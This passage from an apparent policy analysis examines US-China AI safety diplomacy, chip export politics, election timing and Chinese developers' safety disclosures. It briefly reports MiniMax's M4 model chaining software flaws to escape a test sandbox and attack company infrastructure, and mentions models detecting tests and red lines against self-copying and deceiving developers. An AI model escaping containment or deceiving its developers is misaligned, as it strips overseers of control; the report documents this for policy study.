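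Neither Washington nor Beijing took up the executives' larger proposals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against an "us-vs.-them clique" in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models, according to *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Britain was more receptive. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the executives were right and that Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency. The American executives publicly disagreed with their own government, so they were clearly not speaking for it, but they did not change its position.

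### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Nvidia designs most of the chips that American export controls restrict, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that it should be allowed to sell more of them to China. He says that Chinese developers who cannot buy American chips will buy Huawei's, and that their money will help Huawei catch up. Programmers write AI software for particular chips, so America could lose control of the standard for AI software if Chinese developers, who by Huang's estimate include about half of the world's AI researchers, stop writing for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also needs the revenue to pay for research at home.

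Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. When Washington began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for chips it could no longer sell. Even so, Huang's point about Huawei has some support, because Chinese officials have urged companies to buy domestic chips instead of the H20. But this also weakens his case, because if Beijing is determined to replace American chips, Nvidia's sales may only fill the gap until Huawei is ready. In arguing about who wins the market, Huang also does not address whether more compute would help Chinese companies build a dangerous model sooner.

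In 2025 Nvidia got much of what it wanted. Huang met Trump in July, and within a week Nvidia announced that the government would license the H20. They met again in December, a few days before Trump allowed sales of the H200. That month Congress also left the GAIN AI Act out of its annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, and Nvidia had lobbied against it.

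The timing suggests that Huang's access to Trump mattered, but Trump also had his own reasons, including the government's cut of the sales and his trade truce with Xi. Nvidia did not get its way when its wishes conflicted with other pressures. It could not prevent the H20 restriction in April 2025, and in November 2026 the rule on rented computing threatened some of its sales to foreign data centres. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, mainly for Nvidia's chips. This discretion will probably attract more lobbying, because it is easier to persuade one official about one buyer than to change a published rule.

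For safety talks, it may matter more that the companies did not ask for safety tests as a condition of the chip sales. Washington gained money and trade terms from the sales but did not require the buyers to test their models. Nvidia had no commercial reason to suggest this, since every condition slows a sale. Anthropic wants tighter controls and would rather the chips were not exported at all. Selling or renting compute in return for safety tests therefore has no obvious corporate sponsor, and officials who want it will have to propose it themselves.

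### Who speaks for Chinese companies

DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, were also expected to speak at the Security Council. Stanciuc relayed a Reuters report from the day before the meeting that several Chinese companies had been invited to speak, although one source warned that the plans could change. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-owned Global Times on the day of the meeting, quoted Chinese experts who presented the invitation as recognition that AI governance needs Chinese companies.

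Xinhua's report on the meeting names four invited speakers, none from a Chinese company. It is unclear whether DeepSeek and Moonshot declined, attended without speaking or failed to get permission. In the published accounts, China's ambassador defends open models, but no Chinese developer explains how it tests them.

Some Chinese executives speak about frontier risk. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), recently discussed recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI system helps to build the next. New abilities could then arrive faster than people can test them. Tang said this will need international cooperation to guarantee safety "for not just one country, but for all the world" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). This reasoning is sound, because a country that stops such a process at home gets little protection if a runaway system can reach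 it from abroad.

Tang also has a commercial interest. The United States put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, and a company cut off from American suppliers would benefit from better relations. His remark was safe to make in China, too. Thorbecke also cites Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, who sees AI safety as too big for any single company, industry or country. When an executive and an official say nearly the same thing, outsiders cannot tell whether the executive is independently worried or just knows what is permitted. If a Chinese company publicly reported that one of its own models had escaped from a test, that would be more informative, because it would embarrass both the company and its regulators.

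The US government also constrains American companies, and in June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. But Amodei and Altman could contradict Trump's policy at the UN in the same week that he stated it there. A Chinese executive who contradicted Xi that way would take a far greater risk. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, which also limits whom they can meet.

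Chinese AI companies' dependence on the government has one advantage for diplomacy. A safety promise from Zhipu would mean little if Beijing opposed it, but if Beijing backed it, officials would have strong means to make the company comply. An American company, by contrast, can usually drop a voluntary promise when its competitors do.

### Where scientists and companies meet unofficially

Unofficial meetings let Chinese researchers and company staff discuss technical problems without negotiating for their government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, shortly before the Bletchley summit. They bring together a small group of mainly senior scientists, including Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

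At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power in ways people have not approved, substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its abilities. In Venice that September, they called for research on verification and for governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set red lines that outsiders could verify.

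The red lines covered much of what officials discussed later. Two months after the Beijing meeting, the ministers in Seoul named unauthorised self-copying and help with chemical and biological weapons as severe dangers, though no public evidence shows they took the idea from the scientists. Amodei's proposed ban and Tang's worry about self-improvement also match items on the list. But the scientists could not bind any company, and they did not specify how testers would decide that a model had crossed a line.

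The Singapore Consensus came out of a larger and more technical meeting, the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, for which Singapore brought together researchers, companies and government testers in May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July. Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. No contributor lists DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu as an employer.

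Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues produced two documents. The main one sets research priorities for assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling them after release and helping society withstand failures. On loss of control, for example, they want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. For open-weight models, they recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data, since this is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

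The companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, with technical practices drawn from industry and rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. One, "least privilege", means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. Another, "interruptibility", means people can stop it while it is working. American and Chinese companies could both adopt these without revealing how they train their models.

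Staff from the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes contributed, as did researchers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. The three safety institutes belong to the testing network that has no Chinese member, so Singapore gave their staff a way to work on testing problems with Chinese counterparts without anyone having to decide whether China should join. No contributor lists the American institute as an affiliation, so the meeting did not fill that gap between the American and Chinese governments.

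Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe their Singapore text as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". They believe that sharing safety research usually does competitors little harm, except where it involves sensitive intellectual property. They also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but companies lack strong enough incentives to use them. Technical meetings cannot supply those incentives, but governments could, through rules that apply to all competitors. In writing those rules, they could draw on the Singapore text's list of practices, which engineers from both countries have already discussed.

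### The argument that a slowdown would hand China the lead

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that America was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle AI's growth. Other opponents of a slowdown worry that the lead is too small to risk. They say that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them, and the world will get the same dangerous models from developers who answer to the Communist Party. Thorbecke calls this America's favourite "but-China" argument.

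The argument that slowing down would let China take the lead is strong against a long pause by the United States alone, because Chinese developers are only about three months behind and might be no more careful than American ones. It is weak against a mutual slowdown that each side could verify, so it supports working on verification and does not support refusing talks.

The argument against delay based on Chinese competition is also weaker than it looks when the delay is short. OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest competitors, so a company that skips a few weeks of testing may well be worried about an American rival, even if it cites China. And if Anthropic is right that Chinese progress depends in significant part on copying American models, a slower American frontier would leave Chinese developers with less to copy. They might catch up, but they would find it harder to pull ahead.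 A company that accuses China of copying should account for this when it estimates how much a delay would help China.

Bengio told the Council that the race is a product of the companies' choices, "not a law of nature." Altman partly agreed, since he denied that OpenAI was in a race it could not leave. Bengio perhaps made slowing down sound too easy, because a company that chooses to slow down cannot make its rivals do the same. Each may prefer a slower race but refuse to go first, which is the best reason for governments to be involved.

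Thorbecke thinks Chinese safety research is undermining the "but-China" argument. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic ingredients of loss of control were already present and measurable. This shows that Chinese scientists take the danger seriously, but not that Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did. Moonshot's decision to reduce the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence that companies might hold back, because some customers would presumably have paid for those abilities. Chinese developers could also make the same argument about the United States, since Trump rejected new guardrails in September. In November, however, he said that he and Xi had agreed some were needed.

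Governments can get more useful information from companies by asking questions whose answers others can check. An incident report usually comes with logs and often with a victim who can confirm it, as Hugging Face did. Companies with opposing interests can also test each other's claims. If Nvidia and Anthropic both had to estimate for officials how much an extra 100,000 chips would speed up Chinese developers, each would have good reason to look for mistakes in the other's estimate. Governments are most likely to be misled when a company predicts what China would do during an American pause, because nobody can check the prediction in advance and nearly every company that offers one has a commercial interest in the answer.

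## Elections and the timing of commitments

Companies can advise and lobby, but presidents make the agreements. An American president has to negotiate any deal with Xi Jinping and also defend it to voters. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*. A leader negotiates with foreign counterparts and also with legislators, party figures, government agencies and interest groups at home, and a move that makes sense in one negotiation can be a mistake in the other.

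Putnam uses "ratification" for whatever has to happen at home before a deal takes effect, which could be a Senate vote or the cooperation of the officials who must carry it out. A leader's "win-set" is all the deals that would be ratified at home. Two governments can agree only on a deal that is in both win-sets.

Suppose Washington and Beijing are considering four commitments, listed from least to most demanding for the United States: a promise to talk, a hotline, shared test methods and a cap on training. Trump's supporters would accept anything short of the cap. Xi's colleagues see no point in the first two and would accept only shared test methods or the cap. The two presidents can then agree on shared test methods. If an election approaches and Trump can no longer defend anything beyond a hotline, no option is acceptable to both sides, even if both presidents still want a deal.

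Elections also make promises less reliable. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, when a government breaks its word because it benefits from cheating, from involuntary defection, when a leader cannot get a deal accepted at home. A promise that a successor drops is close to involuntary defection, because the leader who made it may have been sincere. A foreign government that expects a change of leader will give less in return for a promise.

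Putnam's main example shows both effects. At the Bonn summit in 1978, Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. He then chose a schedule that ended in October 1981, because his domestic advisers wanted the unpopular step to come after the presidential election. Carter lost, but the promise was still kept because Ronald Reagan also wanted to free oil prices, and he lifted the remaining controls within days of taking office.

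### Elections and AI diplomacy since 2023

| Date | AI diplomacy | Nearest elections |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley summit | US presidential vote a year away; British election due by January 2025 |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks | 25 weeks before the US vote |
| 16 November 2024 | Nuclear statement in Lima | 11 days after the US vote, with Biden leaving office |
| 2025 | No official talks | No national election in the United States |
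| 13–15 May 2026 | Agreement in Beijing to hold a dialogue | Almost 25 weeks before the midterms |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Texts on the dialogue and the incident channel | Under six weeks before the midterms |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen meeting | 16 days after the midterms |

Inviting China to Bletchley hurt Rishi Sunak politically, as Liz Truss's letter showed, but he did not have to call an election for more than a year. The summit series also doesn't depend on any one government staying in office, because different countries host it. When Sunak lost the election in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, France had already agreed to host the next one, so the series continued.

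The Geneva talks and the Beijing agreement came almost the same length of time before a US election. Geneva led to no second round, while the Beijing agreement led to a first exchange in September, so an approaching election can't by itself explain the difference. The stakes also differed. In 2024 Biden's party could lose the presidency, which gave Beijing a reason to wait and see who would win. Trump's term runs until January 2029 whatever the midterm results, and he cannot run again.

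Lima only partly fits the theory. Biden was not facing another election, so he was free to agree. But Xi also agreed, even though Biden had only nine weeks left in office. Xi probably had little reason to worry about the next president, because the text repeated existing American policy and required no further action.

The change of administration did far more damage to the dialogue. Under Trump, the United States declined to back the Paris statement or the second International AI Safety Report, and official talks on AI did not resume until 2026. Trump could end the Geneva talks without repudiating them because a dialogue, unlike a statement of principle, lapses if nobody arranges the next meeting.

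### What Trump said and did in September 2026

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to the Chinese. Two days later Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September, before his talks with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for human control of AI. The White House announced the channel the next night.

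Roytburg saw this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match, but the two are easier to reconcile than they seem. A hotline between two governments would not regulate AI globally or restrict what companies build, so Trump could agree to one and still leave AI more or less as it was.

He also had a reason to talk this way during a campaign. In mid-September, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quoted a Politico poll which found that many Americans, especially Trump's voters, put a high priority on staying ahead of other countries, including China. But he had already said much the same to Fox News in May, so he may simply have meant it.

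Putnam writes that people will tolerate some difference between what a leader says at the domestic and international negotiating tables, but "in the end either energy prices rise or they don't." Similarly, the incident channel will either carry warnings or it won't. In September the two governments postponed the questions that would decide whether it does, such as what counts as an incident, until after the midterms. That looks like Carter's delay over oil prices, although people close to the Chinese negotiators blamed a shortage of time.

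### Would voters have punished an agreement?

A safety agreement with China would not obviously have lost Trump votes. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 adults in the last week of September, found that 64% of adults and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails.

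Americans had also become less hostile to dealing with Beijing. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reported that more than half supported cooperation and engagement with China, including a growing number of Republicans. Together, these surveys suggest that a deal to make AI safer could win votes if people are frightened enough of AI, contrary to the usual theory.

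But people can want AI slowed and want better relations with China without wanting a joint limit. The Politico poll came closest to asking about that. In it, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trust in China is also low. After the Shenzhen meeting, YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) found that 28% considered China an enemy and another 32% considered it unfriendly. Someone who wants American companies to slow down may still object to relying on China's word that its companies will do the same.

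Neither party could be sure of gaining from the issue. A Quinnipiac poll found that voters preferred the Democrats on AI by 42% to 29%. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll two weeks earlier. AP-NORC found the parties almost level, with 39% trusting neither. These differences suggest that many people had no firm view of which party would handle AI better.

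Trump's conduct suggests that he did not expect an AI agreement with Xi to win votes. If he had, he would presumably have boasted about it before the midterms. Instead, he kept dismissing guardrails while his officials negotiated an agreement.

### AI in the midterm campaign

Voters acted on AI in November, but mostly where it affected their own towns. They rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A nearby data centre can raise electricity bills and use up land, but few people will notice whether Washington and Beijing have a working hotline.

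Super PACs put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional races. These groups can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose main donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

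The largest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina's Senate race, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

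Most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, so the swing against their party probably explains these results better than the money or voters' views on AI regulation. Hashim (2026) expects the election to transform AI policy, but concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide how people voted outside some local races and ballot measures.

### What the new Congress can change

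Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cited an Associated Press count showing that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. Hashim wrote the morning after the election that the party might end up with 56 senators. He expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models.

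With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take eleven Republican senators and two-thirds of the House. Hashim thinks Trump might sign the bill, partly because the defeat could turn him against the advisers who opposed regulation. That is possible, but it is a guess about how he would react.

A law requiring American companies to test AI systems before release could matter more for cooperation with China than anything Congress says about China. The September texts are not treaties, so Trump could agree to them without a Senate vote, and his successor can drop them the same way. A testing law would bind American companies until Congress repealed it. American negotiators could then tell Beijing what their own developers must do before a release, and those requirements would still apply after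 Trump leaves office in January 2029.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has sponsored an AI bill with a Republican colleague, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Her article belongs to a series about the next presidential election called "2028: The AI Election".

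A Democratic Congress will not necessarily favour talks with Beijing. In May Semafor asked three senators about the planned dialogue. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported it. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and feared intellectual property theft. More Democrats in Congress could increase support for domestic AI rules without increasing support for an agreement with China.

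A divided government could also help Trump negotiate. Putnam points out that a leader constrained by domestic politics can press for better terms by saying that nothing else would pass. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned that the treaty would have to satisfy 67 senators. Trump can now say something similar about chips, and Xi has good reason to believe him. But Xi also has more reason to doubt that Trump could deliver on a larger concession.

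### Who ratifies a deal in China

Xi faces no competitive national election, but he still needs others to carry out the agreements he signs. Putnam stresses that ratification need not be democratic, citing the Japanese military's special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. China's armed forces could similarly resist a limit on military AI. The commerce ministry, the internet regulator and the large developers would all have views on a rule about models. Outsiders see little of this bargaining, so they find it hard to tell whether a domestic constraint is real or an excuse.

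China's nearest equivalent to an election is the Communist Party congress, which meets every five years and is next due in autumn 2027. It will choose a new Central Committee, which formally selects the party's top leaders. Xi has led the party since 2012 and could stay on. In the months before the congress, officials who hope for promotion may not want to be blamed for concessions to the United States, which would slow technical negotiations even if Xi felt secure. But a leader preparing for another term might also want calm relations with Washington, and the public record of the AI talks does not show which effect is stronger.

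The party congress could still replace Bessent's Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng. He will be 72 by then, past the age at which Politburo members have usually retired. If Xi remains, a change of leader is less likely to undo a Chinese promise than an American one. But Xi could abandon a promise more easily than an American president could, because no legislature or court would stop him.

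### How far elections explain the record

The talks since Bletchley cover one American presidential election, one set of midterms and one change of administration. Almost any theory could fit so few cases, but the simple theory that concessions are harder near elections doesn't fit them well. The two governments held no official talks on AI in 2025, when the United States had no national election and concessions should have been easiest. Their most concrete written commitment, the incident channel, came less than six weeks before a vote.

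The Shenzhen meeting seems to fit the theory better. In September Trump wanted to leave AI as it was, and sixteen days after the midterms he said that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed. But the date of that meeting was set by the APEC summit, and the September texts already included a promise of another exchange in November. Trump also gave no details, so the election may have freed him to say more about AI without changing what he was willing to do.

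The timing of the next election seems to have mattered less than who held office and whether that person was alarmed. Elections matter mainly because they can replace that person. 2027 is the best year left in Trump's term for a commitment that takes months to work out, because it falls between the midterms and the presidential primaries, which start in early 2028. The UN dialogue in New York, the Geneva summit and Britain's G20 presidency are all in 2027. The Party congress is that autumn, which gives negotiators a reason to settle the details of the incident channel before then.

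## What developers and regulators did after signing

When Liz Truss asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw China's invitation to Bletchley, she predicted that Beijing would not keep to what it agreed there. The Seoul summit six months later is a better test of her prediction than the Bletchley Declaration, which committed its signatories to little. In Seoul, companies, one of them Chinese, made specific promises about frontier risk, with a deadline.

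### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and one, Zhipu, was Chinese. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds for the level of risk it considered intolerable, and explain how it would check whether a model was near one and what precautions it would then take. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

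That last promise goes further than anything the two governments have signed, because a company that kept it might have to give up a product. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, and nobody can fine a company that breaks the promise.

About a dozen companies had published a framework by the Paris summit or soon after it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before they signed, so the commitments could not have prompted those frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft. Zhipu and the French developer Mistral missed the deadline.

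Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The frameworks were due by that summit, so it is unclear what deadline applied to these two companies.

Zhipu released its next major model, GLM-4.5, in mid-2025, more than a year after signing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveys the safeguards that developers describe in their technical reports, and its entry for GLM-4.5 reads "No Mention" throughout. The release therefore does not suggest that Zhipu was doing the work without publishing a framework. The entries for a South Korean model from LG and two older models from Britain's Stability AI look the same, so such omissions aren't unique to China.

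Truss's prediction was therefore right about the one Chinese company that signed early enough to be judged. It would also have been right about the French company Mistral, although nobody had warned Sunak against inviting France.

### The Chinese industry's version

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed their own set of safety commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, organised the effort. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for serious dangers, protect their data and systems, and be more open about their models' capabilities and risks.

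Singer (2025) saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries. Their commitments covered similar subjects, but the Chinese companies did not promise to publish thresholds or to withhold a model that crossed one. Those are the two parts of the Seoul text that an outsider could most easily hold them to. A company that signed in December could set up a small safety team and publish nothing without clearly breaking its commitments.

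DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed the domestic version, though they had never signed the Seoul text. A promise made under the industry ministry's oversight may matter more to them than one made to foreign governments.

### What 857 releases show

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, measured how much Chinese developers publish about safety. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu. Reuters reported the findings on 9 October 2026, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures.

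For each of the 857 releases, they looked for a published safety-test result that they could match to that specific model. They found one for 31 releases (3.6%) and no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. The other 13 presumably had some discussion of safety but no result for the specific model.

Developers published a result at or before launch for only nine of the 31 releases. For the other 22, they published it later, when customers were already using the model or had downloaded it. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke is therefore too generous in describing the 3.6% as releases "accompanied by" a safety report.

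The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse on frontier risk than they were. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, and most of those cannot have been frontier models. The figure gives a small speech-recognition model the same weight as a flagship, although the small model doesn't need testing for whether it could help someone with pathogens. The count also starts three years before the Seoul summit. A figure covering only each company's strongest model since May 2024 would be more useful. The published accounts include no comparable count for American developers.

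Companies may also test models without telling the public. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the government think tank whose benchmark covers politically sensitive content as well as safety. In July 2025 CAICT rated fifteen models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It put one in its safest category, three at low risk and nine at medium risk, and presumably rated the other two as higher risk. But most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, so a hospital could not have used them to choose between two models.

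Chinese companies had already answered this kind of criticism. In The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026), industry insiders said they were reducing risks in their own way and critics should not judge them through a Western lens. That is a fair reply to foreign objections about what counts as harmful speech in China, but a poor answer to questions about whether a model helps with cyberattacks.

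### What changed in 2026

The SemiAnalysis count ended just as several Chinese companies began to publish more. Thorbecke lists changes at five of them. In early December, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reported further steps by DeepSeek and new ones by MiniMax.

| Company | What it did in 2026 | Did it sign the Seoul commitments? |
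|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page system card for Hy4, with outside evaluations of frontier risks | No |
| DeepSeek | Paid a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control; published a policy on systemic risk | No |
| Moonshot | Reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | No |
| Zhipu | Reviewed GLM 5.3 for security, then released the weights in stages | Yes, in May 2024 |
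| Alibaba | Added guardrails to its latest flagship and kept a stronger version closed | No |
| MiniMax | Left some abilities out of the public version of M4 | Yes, in February 2025 |

Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks in a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. That makes its card better evidence than other companies' announcements, because an outside tester has a reputation to lose. The card's value still depends on how much access Tencent gave the testers and whether it could veto what they wrote.

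DeepSeek's new policy sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but the policy is roughly the kind of document that the signatories promised. DeepSeek published it 22 months after the Seoul deadline.

MiniMax said that during testing and training, M4 had shown it could chain software flaws together to escape from a sandbox, the sealed environment in which developers test a model, and to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its internal defences as a result. Few Chinese companies have disclosed anything similar about their own models. The disclosure is embarrassing, but it also advertises M4's abilities, since the same announcement described the model's skill at finding flaws and breaking encryption schemes. MiniMax says it will provide the restricted abilities only to a limited set of Chinese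 research institutions, much as Anthropic kept Mythos to approved partners.

Zhipu's case shows that a review can change little. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) described the staged release of GLM 5.3 in mid-August and what it called a "billion-dollar" bet on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A staged release gives defenders only some extra weeks, and even after Zhipu's review, the published model could write the cheap Firefox attacks that Epoch AI reported in October.

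### A safety institute for foreign meetings

The summits' clearest effect in China was the creation of an AI safety institution. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, and Singer and colleagues found that this encouraged a group of well-connected Chinese experts to seek one for China. Several panellists welcomed the idea at a conference in Beijing in June 2024. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to fill that role, and some put up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute.

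The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, so the government did not have to choose among them. Its launch document called for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, which was stronger language than anything in the Paris statement.

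CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. When Singer and colleagues studied it in June 2025, its website was only in English, its telephone number and address were Tsinghua's, and it had no apparent staff or budget of its own. Britain's institute, by contrast, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, but the association itself did not, and it had no power to make developers hand over their models.

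The association's English name puts "safety" before "development" and its Chinese name reverses them, to suit two audiences. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions, although the experts who built it seemed sincerely worried about catastrophe.

Foreign influence is easier to see among researchers than in government. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, Concordia AI's database recorded a couple of Chinese papers on AI safety a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. At one research event, the speakers credited earlier work by Britain's AI Security Institute and by American groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which they had learned from through published research, without needing a summit or a signed agreement.

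### Frameworks, courts and a planned law

In September 2026 China issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document that sorts AI risks and recommends responses. Thorbecke writes that the new version explicitly adds loss of control. The first version, issued in September 2024, had already warned that a future system might copy itself and try to seize control from humans, but companies and testers can now plan for loss of control as an explicit category. The framework is still guidance, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

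China's binding rules mostly deal with dangers other than frontier risks. The 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to assess the safety of their services, mainly to stop politically sensitive output. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around that summer's Shanghai conference, found that the authorities still concentrated on information security and content. Even a safety benchmark that the industry ministry was helping to build addressed data leaks and false answers, according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026).

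Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) presents the existing system as a gate that Beijing could also use for dangerous models. That is plausible, because officials who can delay a chatbot over a political answer have the administrative means to delay it over its ability to assist cyberattacks. But they would need different tests and experts, and they would have to cover downloadable weights as well as services offered to the Chinese public.

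Chinese courts have added another source of pressure. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes a recent Supreme People's Court opinion on harm caused by AI. For software, a victim must show that the provider was at fault, and the official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as a system becomes more autonomous. A company sued over a runaway agent would want records showing that it had tested for that danger. It might be less keen to publish them, since a victim's lawyer could use them to show that the company knew about the danger.

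Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. It could regulate training and internal testing, which the present rules hardly cover. However, the State Council listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it, so the announcement is weak evidence of what developers will have to do.

### The same test for the United States

The United States changed its policy more sharply than China did. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump rescinded it within hours of taking office in January 2025. The founding director of the American AI safety institute resigned soon afterwards. The United States had pledged $11 million to the international testing network, including $3.8 million through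 the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration then largely dismantled.

None of this violated the Bletchley Declaration, which lets each government choose its own policy. But a Chinese official could still point out that the United States, the country most worried about Chinese compliance, had abandoned its own main safety rule fifteen months after the summit. The reversal was only partial, because when the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, it kept many of the institute's core functions.

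By the summer of 2026 the administration was intervening in model releases without a settled procedure. Eleven days after the administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that officials were still debating how the company should release the two models.

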